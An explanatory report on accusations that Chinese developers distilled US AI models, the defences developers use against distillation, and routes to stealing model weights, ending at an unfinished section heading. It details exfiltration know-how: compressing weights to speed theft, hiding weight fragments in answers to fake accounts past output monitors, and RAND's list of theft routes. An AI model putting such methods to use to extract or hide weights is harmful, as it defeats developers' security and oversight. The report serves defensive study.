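In early 2025, OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, "may have improperly distilled" its models. A year later, in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives, OpenAI attributed DeepSeek's rapid progress to "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on OpenAI and other US developers (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). The memo, which Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* dates to 12 February, claimed that Chinese companies had moved on from extracting reasoning to longer processes that also generate, clean and rank data. According to Just Security, OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to access US models.

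In the same month, Google reported that someone had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts in a single attempt to clone it. Google blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive advantage, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

Anthropic published the most detailed account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, on 23 February 2026. The company accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them (about four-fifths) to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 (about 1%) to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

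Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the developers went through resellers, whose networks of accounts replace any that Anthropic bans. To connect the accounts with particular companies, it relied on internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It also gave evidence specific to each developer:

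- DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and details of the requests led to particular researchers.
- Details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff.
- The timing of MiniMax's requests matched its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

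Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in these attributions. The kinds of evidence it lists could well justify that confidence, but it did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check them. According to TechInformed, none of the three developers had replied publicly or answered journalists' questions at the time.

### Later accusations and replies

According to Lawfare, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, in a letter to US lawmakers in June. Alibaba did not respond to a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The newspaper's article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime. Tian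 called distillation a widely used technique and said Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" for its competitors.

The dispute grew after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said within hours that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. Moonshot denied that K3 was a product of distillation.

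China's Ministry of Commerce also replied, flatly denying that Chinese companies had distilled US models while arguing that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's introduction to its translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. As quoted in CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026), the ministry also said it was "understood" that many US companies had distilled Chinese models, but that wording offers no evidence.

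By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese developers. The table compares its two public accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period for the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
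| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total | |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No total | |

The figures cover periods that differ too much for a ranking by size. Alibaba's September figure overlaps with the one in the June letter, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Dividing the traffic between companies may also be difficult, because Anthropic found that some accounts it linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

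In the September report, Anthropic also says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved exchanges for training. It counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot in ten days. Some contained passwords, company documents or police data, and the customers had no way of knowing that a US company would receive them. Xiaomi allegedly answered its users without Claude but later replayed their conversations to it. Anthropic says SenseTime bought other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and that MiniMax set up a shell company to resell access to US models.

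In the same month, the NSA, the FBI and the US cyber-defence agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

OpenAI made a new accusation on 30 September, saying that people associated with Moonshot were at the centre of a July campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI counted 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users but did not say how many users had links to Moonshot or how many requests worked. OpenAI described the attempts as "not necessarily successful". This is much stronger evidence that someone tried to extract the reasoning than that Moonshot trained a model on it.

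### How much did the data help?

Anthropic claims that the developers it accused in February owe their rapid advances "in significant part" to abilities extracted from US models. It says its own tests produced large gains from fewer exchanges than these developers collected. It also says Alibaba used the data to help train three generations of Qwen. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models.

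Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed this to Reuters, saying distillation was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. NDTV adds that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. The Shanghai researchers who trained on o1's answers had themselves warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

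The number of exchanges is little help in settling the question. Five thousand well-chosen answers can make a useful training set, and many of the millions of exchanges Anthropic counted had other purposes. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up outputs it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build its own training software. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributed to China's AI sector as a whole.

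A direct test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the disputed data, and compare the results. Only the accused developers could do this with their own data and methods, and they have little reason to publish the answer. Anthropic has an interest in a large estimate because the company supports US limits on chip exports to China. It acknowledges that if Chinese developers had caught up mostly by their own efforts, that would suggest the limits were failing. The evidence that several Chinese developers collected US models' answers on a large scale is fairly strong, given that Chinese papers openly describe smaller projects of this kind. Nobody has shown publicly how much worse the finished models would have been without those answers.

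### Is "theft" the right word?

Google described the attempt to clone Gemini as intellectual property theft. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called illicit distillation "IP theft and industrial espionage", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). On this view, a developer spends heavily to give a model its abilities, and a competitor takes them through fake accounts for a fraction of the cost. Anthropic also says that resellers pay with stolen credit cards and use stolen API keys. That is plainly theft from the owners of the cards and keys, but whether copying the model's abilities is also theft is a separate question.

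Copying a model through its interface is arguably not theft, because the developer still has the weights and the customer has received answers that the service exists to provide. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to build competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid it without permission. Breaking such terms is ordinarily a breach of contract. NDTV notes that distillation itself is not illegal, and even US Commerce Department officials told their Chinese counterparts only that some of this activity could amount to intellectual-property theft. When Anthropic accused the three developers in February, it had announced no lawsuit against them, so there was no court ruling to rely on.

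Critics also object that the accusers built their own models from other people's work. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. The settlement covered about 500,000 works at around $3,000 each. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, mentions a separate case over scraping Reddit. He observes that US developers defend their own data collection as fair use while demanding action against foreign competitors. China's Ministry of Commerce likewise accuses the US of a double standard.

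This objection weakens the accusers' moral position more than their factual claims. Anthropic's treatment of authors has no bearing on whether MiniMax used fraudulent accounts, and one company's breach does not excuse another's. But a developer that calls training on its outputs without permission theft needs to explain why training on a writer's books without permission is different. The developer could answer that its model learns from books to do many other things, whereas a distilled model competes directly with the model it was trained on. Writers whose readers now ask a chatbot instead could also say that the chatbot competes directly with them.

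## Can copying through the interface be detected or prevented?

Anything in an answer that helps a customer can also help to train a copy of the model. A researcher may ask for every step of a proof, and a rival company can request the same steps and train on them. Leaving steps out makes the answer worse for both. Developers can still withhold information accompanying the answer, reword the answer to make it less useful for training, search for accounts that work together, or mark the text so that they can recognise a copy later. Marking only provides evidence after the copying, while the other measures can prevent it or stop it early.

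### Summaries in place of reasoning

Withholding full token scores helps protect a model's last layer but doesn't prevent distillation, which needs only text. To protect their models' reasoning, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show customers a summary of it instead of the original.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much a summary reveals. They had a weak public model write approximate reasoning from the summaries and final answers, trained a student model on the result, and then trained the student further by reinforcement learning on maths problems. Many developers train their own reasoning models in these two stages, but the researchers knew of no earlier test of a distillation defence that included the reinforcement learning stage.

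In the first experiment, the teacher was a public model whose full reasoning was visible. Immediately after distillation, a student with 3 billion parameters did worse when trained on the rebuilt reasoning than when trained on the original. After reinforcement learning, the gap essentially disappeared on the two harder maths benchmarks. The results were similar for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, whose hidden reasoning the researchers had extracted for comparison. They couldn't make this comparison for Gemini 3.6 Flash because Google had already blocked the extraction method.

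Distillation seems to widen the range of problems that a student model can solve occasionally, and reinforcement learning then makes it solve them more reliably. A reward can strengthen a solution only if the student sometimes finds it. If rough reasoning raised the student's chance of solving a problem from zero to 2%, the student would have an 87% chance of finding at least one correct solution in 100 tries. The rebuilt reasoning therefore doesn't have to match the original, as long as it helps the student find a correct solution some of the time.

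These experiments covered only maths and small student models, so they don't show how well summaries protect a leading model's skill at long programming tasks. Summaries also make more work for anyone copying the model, and they can keep customers from seeing passwords or API keys that it has memorised.

Refusing all questions on a subject can give more protection against copying, if the developer is willing to stop serving customers who need those answers. Javaheri and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that Claude Fable 5's refusal to answer cybersecurity questions stopped a rival from using it to improve the cyber abilities of the rival's own model. Such a refusal also denies answers to people who defend computer networks.

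### Changing the words so that they teach less

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed changing how the teacher chooses its words. The developer takes a small stand-in for the unknown student and makes a second copy of it, with the weights moved slightly in the direction that makes it worse at a chosen task. If the worsened copy gives a token a higher probability than the stand-in does, training on that token tends to push a student in the same bad direction. The teacher therefore scores each possible next token $v$ as

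$$\frac{\log p_T(v)}{\tau}+\lambda\,\frac{\log p_{P'}(v)-\log p_P(v)}{\epsilon},$$

where $p_T$, $p_P$ and $p_{P'}$ are the probabilities from the teacher, the stand-in and the worsened copy, and $\epsilon$ is the size of the change in weights. The first term favours tokens the teacher would normally choose, with $\tau$ controlling randomness. The second favours tokens that harm a student, and the developer sets its strength with $\lambda$.

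On maths problems, the teacher could still get 70% right while a student trained on its reasoning did worse than it would have without distillation. When the researchers instead made the teacher's output more random, the teacher's accuracy had to fall to 20% before the student did as badly. The student and the stand-in came from different model families, so the developer may not need to know which model the copyist is training.

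However, accuracy understates the harm to ordinary users. In one published example, from a setting with about 71% accuracy, the model was asked about a painter's sales. It began its reasoning by repeating the word "fiber" several times and saying it was not designed to help with sales calculations, but then gave the right answer. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) therefore argues that tests should also measure whether the reasoning is fluent and usable.

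Javaheri and colleagues tested this defence too, at three strengths that reduced the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three weakened the student immediately after distillation. After reinforcement learning, the students trained at the two lower strengths performed almost as well as one trained on unaltered reasoning, and better than a model that had received reinforcement learning alone. Only the strength that reduced the teacher's performance by 86% did lasting harm to the student. The researchers doubt that a company would accept even the 10% loss.

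Other methods rewrite the reasoning after the model has produced it. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), one such method reduced students' accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro to about 10%, close to guessing. A simpler version that replaced 30 individual tokens had little effect. A copyist who notices altered text can discard it or have another model reword it, so *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tries to avoid discovery by changing only a few influential passages. Good results for students that received no reinforcement learning would not show that either method's protection survives such training.

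### Finding accounts that work together

A provider can rarely identify copying from a single request. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, which many customers might write. The company considers such prompts a sign of distillation when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. It also uses classifiers to look for attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning.

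Copyists can avoid attention by spreading their requests across many accounts. Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with other customers' requests. The exchanges that Anthropic reported in February averaged about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. At that rate, eight accounts could collect 5,000 answers, about as many as the Shanghai researchers selected from o1. A small, careful campaign may therefore be much harder to find than those Anthropic reported.

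Javaheri and colleagues think that today's account detection works mostly in hindsight. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training, but by Anthropic's count the campaign still produced millions of exchanges. In its account, Anthropic doesn't say what share of campaigns its systems miss or what share of honest customers they wrongly flag.

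Developers can help each other by sharing information, because a network that one company bans may move to another. Anthropic says it gives technical details of these campaigns to other developers, cloud providers and the authorities. Including cloud providers is important because copyists can reach the same model through several sellers, each of which sees only part of the traffic.

### How small biases reveal a copy

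A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's text with a secret key. The main method tested in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) uses the key and the two preceding tokens to select a random quarter of the vocabulary at each step, then makes the model more likely to choose a token from that quarter. Readers don't notice the pattern, but a student model trained on the text picks up a faint version of it.

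To test a suspected copy, the developer counts how many of its tokens fall in the favoured quarters. A model that never trained on the watermarked text should score about 25%. If $S$ of $N$ tokens are favoured, the distance from chance, in standard deviations, is

$$z=\frac{S-0.25N}{\sqrt{N\times0.25\times0.75}}.$$

A score of about 4.3 corresponds to a p-value of 0.00001, so a model built without copying would score that high about once in 100,000 tests. The table gives the count needed to reach that score. The two larger totals are the numbers of tokens that Sander and colleagues scored in their main tests.

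| Tokens scored | Favoured tokens expected by chance | Favoured tokens needed | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 | About 310 | 31.0% |
| 225,000 | 56,250 | About 57,130 | 25.4% |
| 600,000 | 150,000 | About 151,430 | 25.2% |

A share of 25.4% would mean nothing in a page of text, but it is strong evidence in 225,000 tokens if the tokens are independent. The researchers therefore counted each sequence of three tokens only once and excluded patterns that the model could have copied from the prompt. Without these precautions, the test wrongly flagged models that had never trained on watermarked text.

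The amount of evidence also depends on access to the suspect model. If the developer has the weights, they can feed the model watermarked text and check which token it ranks as most likely at every position. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) describes this procedure, with one point for each predicted token that the watermark favours. If the developer has only API access, they have to send prompts and score the answers.

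Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 100,000 instructions and answers, varying the share that came from a watermarked model. Their test for traces of the watermark in the fine-tuned model was more sensitive when the watermarked model's developer had kept the exact answers it sold to the copyist.

| Access to the suspect | Developer has the answers used for training | Developer doesn't have them |
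|---|---|---|
| Weights | p below $10^{-30}$ with 1% watermarked data | p below $10^{-5}$ with 5% |
| API only | p below $10^{-10}$ with 1% | Needs at least 10% for p below $10^{-5}$ |

The API test took roughly 10,000 queries, assuming answers of 100 tokens. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) puts the requirement at about 1,000. The suspect model's owner might notice a competitor sending that many similar prompts and block the account, as Anthropic would.

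### What weakens the signal

Rewording removes much of a watermark because each favoured quarter depends on the preceding words. With the two-token method, a mark survives only if the token and both of its predecessors do. If a paraphrase kept half of the tokens at random, one in eight three-token sequences would survive ($0.5^3$). If the bias in the student fell by the same factor, the developer would need 64 times as many tokens for equally strong evidence, because $z$ grows only with the square root of $N$. Real paraphrases keep and change words in groups, so this estimate is rough. Sander and colleagues mention rewording as a way to remove the signal but do not measure its effect.

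Many copyists would reword the text anyway. The Shanghai researchers translated o1's answers, and when reasoning is rebuilt from a summary, most of the words come from another model. Watermarks are also harder to add when there are few choices for each token, as in much computer code, and code is one of the things copyists most want.

Further training weakens the signal less. When Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a suspect model a second time, on human-written text, the p-value rose from about $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$, which is still strong evidence.

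A positive test shows that a model trained on watermarked text, but not how its developer obtained the text. People post chatbots' answers online, and contractors may use a chatbot to write training examples without telling their employer. The accuser would also need account records or other evidence to show deliberate copying. Anthropic lists evidence of this kind in its accusations, but no watermark test on the accused companies' models.

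"Fingerprint" can mean several things here. Anthropic uses the word for patterns in customers' behaviour. Some researchers use it for a planted backdoor that makes a copy respond to a secret prompt in a recognisable way. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* describes a fingerprint made by rearranging a model's weights into an identifiable pattern without changing its answers. That could identify a stolen weight file, but a distilled student has its own weights and wouldn't have the pattern.

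### NSTM-4 and later policy

On 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent memorandum NSTM-4 to the heads of US government departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill US frontier AI systems". The memo names no companies (Defense One, 2026).

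Kratsios promised that the government would share information about the campaigns with US developers and help them coordinate. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) adds that officials would help companies detect extraction and work with them on ways to hold those responsible to account. Lawfare called the commitments underwhelming. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the policy institute IAPS, calls for specific accountability mechanisms and for measures that address the copyists' access to advanced chips.

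The day before the memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a stronger measure, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require official assessments of these attacks, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. Both chambers of Congress still have to pass the bill before it can become law.

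In a June memo on military and intelligence use of AI, the president told officials to develop protections against copying with "willing private-sector companies", according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI went further than NSTM-4 by naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew of the activity, according to ExecutiveGov. An advisory can warn US companies and embarrass the companies it names, but it imposes no penalty.

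### Has copying fallen?

No public measurement shows that copying through the interface has fallen. Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges to Chinese developers in February and about 190 million in September, but the two figures cover different companies and periods, and better detection could also have raised the total. Anthropic says it disrupted the operations described in its September report, though the people behind them may have returned with new accounts. To measure a fall, a developer would have to apply the same detection method to its traffic over time and estimate how much copying the method misses.

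Measures against copying already affect honest customers and researchers. When a provider withholds a model's full reasoning, they have less material for checking an answer or studying how the model reached it. Anthropic has also tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because copyists often used those routes. Some customers distil with permission, and OpenAI has sold distillation as a service, so a company that altered all its outputs to harm models trained on them would also harm paying customers.

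The restrictions can also protect established companies from competition. If only the owner of a strong model may distil it, a university or start-up has to find a more expensive way to train a small model. Javaheri and colleagues expect customers to prefer a better model to a better-protected one, so competition would limit how much any one developer can withhold. Developers who agreed to restrict their answers together would avoid that pressure. Sharing details of fraudulent accounts is easier to justify, because it needn't change what honest customers receive.

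## How could a model's weights be stolen, and what protects them?

A thief who copies the weight files gets the model itself, whereas distillation produces only an imitation. The developer can't see the thief's requests, filter them or withdraw the model. The thief can train away the model's refusals and use it to develop white-box attacks on the version the developer still sells.

Using stolen weights costs far less than producing them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief would also need the model's architecture (how its layers fit together), but might be able to infer it from the weights.

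A thief gains less from stealing a model if a similar one is free to download. In May 2026 Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, found that the best models with public weights had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its index of general ability, the gap was about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months, as of October. Public benchmarks may also understate the gap, by almost a factor of two according to *How far behind are open models*. A thief would gain most from a model that the developer had not released, or had released only to selected customers.

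### Routes to the weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts in security and AI and listed 38 ways to steal weights, most of which attackers have already used against other targets. They include distillation and the recovery of a model's last layer, which need only access to the interface. The others mostly involve breaking into the company or getting help from someone inside it:

- **Stolen credentials.** An attacker tricks an employee into giving up a password, or finds a key that someone left exposed, then uses that account to gain wider access.
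- **Software flaws.** An attacker runs code on a machine that leads towards the weights. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a fix had become available.
- **Forgotten copies and wrong settings.** An attacker finds a less protected copy of the weights and avoids the main defences.
- **Insiders.** An attacker bribes or blackmails an employee, or gets an accomplice hired. Employees may also steal on their own initiative.
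- **Suppliers.** An attacker tampers with equipment or software that the company buys, or breaks into a contractor that has access to its systems.
- **Physical access.** An attacker enters a building or plants a device. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

Strong protection against one of these routes doesn't make up for weak protection against another. For example, encrypting the main weight files doesn't protect an unencrypted copy on a researcher's server. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and the seriousness of the threat from insiders. They disagreed more about methods that few attackers besides states can use, such as reading data from a machine's electrical emissions.

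### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines each security level by the attackers a system should be able to stop. For each level, it lists the minimum measures experts thought necessary, which add to those of the level below.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, prompt software updates |
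| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Few people with access, approval by several people, interfaces that make copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, confidential computing |
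| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

These lists summarise expert opinion, and nobody has tested whether a company that follows one would stop the attackers named. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

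RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) applies the same approach to the techniques and know-how used to build models, listing 44 routes and five corresponding levels. Know-how is harder to protect than weights because it is spread across documents, code and people's memories, and an employee can pass some of it on in a short conversation. Weights can run to a terabyte of numbers, far too many to memorise, so a thief has to move a very large file.

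### How long it takes to move a terabyte

If a model has $N$ parameters stored at $b$ bits each, and the thief can send $R$ bits per second, the transfer takes

$$t=\frac{Nb}{R}.$$

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte (8 bits) each, takes up one terabyte. Sending it takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, or about nine days at 10 megabits per second.

A developer can therefore slow a theft, and give its security team longer to notice, by limiting how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. The limit works however well the thief disguises the data. A service that produces only text may need little outgoing capacity, because its answers are usually short. Some of the experts RAND interviewed considered the limit extremely useful and easy to combine with normal service, while others thought it would be ineffective and would seriously harm legitimate use.

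A thief can save some of that time by compressing the weights. Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run, but their compressed versions have to run quickly. A thief can accept a version that works badly until someone retrains it. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), Brown, Rivera and colleagues divided a model's weights into small groups, replaced each group with the closest match from a shared table, and later retrained the restored model to repair the damage.

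They compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small public model, to 1.15 bits per parameter. After retraining on a billion tokens, it scored 54.9% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, compared with 56.5% for the original. The table shows what the same compression would do for the trillion-parameter model.

| Outgoing speed | 8 bits per parameter | 1.15 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 19 minutes |
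| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 1.3 days |

Nobody has shown that a leading model would still work this well after such compression. Qwen2-7B's score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per parameter, though Brown and colleagues retrained it on only a twentieth as much text. They also suggest that Llama-3-70B might still work at 0.1 bits per parameter, because its compressed weights stayed close to the originals, but they did not test how well the compressed model performed.

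### Hiding weights in customers' answers

A careful thief might avoid sending one large file. Brown and colleagues consider an attacker who has taken over the servers and hides pieces of the weights in answers to fake customers. If the model takes up $M$ bits and compression reduces it to a fraction $c$ of its size, the number of days needed is

$$T=\frac{Mc}{E\,n\,s},$$

where $E$ is the number of bits sent to each customer per day, $n$ is the number of fake accounts, and $s$ is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. For a model the size they assume for GPT-4 (1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each), they allow up to 200,000 fake accounts and a hidden share of up to one-tenth. Using those maximum values gives the following times.

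| What each customer receives per day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |

Brown and colleagues say that compression can cut the time needed to steal a model's weights from months to days. That holds for a service that also produces images, but a thief limited to text would still need about six months. They give the thief an 83% chance of finishing undetected in 188 days, but this depends heavily on their assumed 0.1% daily chance of detection, which they call "highly situational". Compressing a model 32-fold would probably also damage it, since Qwen2-1.5B lost eight points on MMLU when compressed slightly less.

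Developers could also check the answers for hidden data. A model normally chooses among likely tokens using a random number, and a developer who records that number can repeat the choice on a separate, trusted server. If the original answer contains tokens that the model would not have chosen, someone may have altered it to carry data. The check has to tolerate small differences, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware.

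Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, tested this method on models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, an attacker avoiding detection could use less than 0.5% of the traffic for hidden data. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out about a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. By then, freely downloadable models might have caught up, if Epoch AI's four-month gap holds. But if the thief could compress the weights from 8 bits to 1.15, the theft would take about 29 days.

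Developers can also slow a thief by compressing customers' answers, which lets them set a lower limit on outgoing data. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, had a model rewrite its answers concisely and then encoded them, which reduced them to about 3% of their original size. A service that could do this for all its traffic could cut its limit about 33-fold, and any theft within that limit would take about 33 times as long.

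They also tried a more extreme method, in which a small model outside the data centre attempts a problem and the large model answers ten yes-or-no questions about the attempt. The small model then solved between 7% and 72% of the problems it had failed but the large model could solve, depending on the benchmark. However, it often did nearly as well when it answered its own questions. On one set of competition maths problems, it did better alone, at 10.8% against 6.9% with the large model's answers. Much of the improvement therefore came from letting the small model try again, and the method is far from replacing full answers.

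### Access, approval and encryption

These traffic controls wouldn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, but developers can make that harder by restricting who can access the files. A researcher who needs to test or fine-tune a model usually doesn't need to copy it, so the company can provide software that does the task without exposing the weights. Some of RAND's experts thought a company should give no more than a few dozen people direct access, while others considered such a sharp cut unnecessary or impractical. Even with a short list, an attacker could still get in by taking over one of those people's accounts or finding a flaw in the software.

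Two-person approval means that nobody can copy or move the weights alone. It is a good defence against one dishonest employee or one stolen account, but two people could still conspire, or an approver could agree to a request without checking it. An attacker who controls the underlying system might also bypass the approval step.

Encryption protects stored weights if a disk is stolen, but an ordinary server has to decrypt them to run the model, and an attacker who controls the server can then copy them. Confidential computing instead decrypts the weights only inside a protected part of the processor. A separate system releases the key only after checking cryptographic evidence that the processor is running approved software. Even the server's administrator should then be unable to read the weights.

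This protection can fail if the processor has a flaw, if an attacker can learn secrets from its timing or power use, or if the approved software can be made to send out the weights. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, but in mid-2024 RAND considered it not yet ready for production.

If the weights leak, a hidden mark could help identify the source. Brown and colleagues took a tenth of a second to embed a 128-bit record of time and place in one layer of a model. They could still read it without errors after training the model on a further 1.2 million tokens. They did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it.

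### Leaks shared by partners

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA models, and someone soon posted them publicly online. In January 2024, a model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face. The head of the French developer Mistral said it was a compressed version of one of Mistral's older models, leaked by an employee of a customer with early access.

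In both cases, the developer had given the weights to outsiders, so nobody had to break into its servers, and monitoring its outgoing traffic would not have helped. Meta and Mistral also released other models openly, so these leaks did less harm than the loss of a model that a company meant to keep private.

### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole trade secrets that his job gave him access to. Prosecutors said he uploaded confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account for about a year from May 2022 while pursuing business ventures in China. According to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026), a jury found that he took more than 2,000 pages about the hardware and software used to train and run large models. The material included designs for Google's chips and for the software that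 makes thousands of them work together.

Published descriptions of the stolen material mention no model weights, so a limit designed to slow the theft of a terabyte would have done little. Even 100 megabytes of documents take only 80 seconds to send at 10 megabits per second.

In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that a judge threw out part of the conviction on 20 August. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* explains that the judge threw out all seven espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding, when he copied the files, knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government.

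The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, saying that the usual range of zero to six months did not reflect how serious the theft was (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The sanctions cover five Chinese entities (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

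### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos

In April 2026, a small group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because it could find software flaws. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic was investigating access through an outside contractor's systems and had found no sign that its own systems were compromised.

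Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, citing Bloomberg, says a contractor's employee used existing access to get in. The unauthorized users guessed the model's online location partly from information exposed in a breach at another company, Mercor. They reportedly gave the model only simple tasks, such as building websites, to avoid attention.

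These users could send requests to Mythos, but there is no public evidence that they obtained its weights. Anthropic could end their access by closing the route, but it could not recall copied weights. The incident is still serious because a model that finds software flaws could do harm quickly.

### Has anyone stolen a frontier model's weights?

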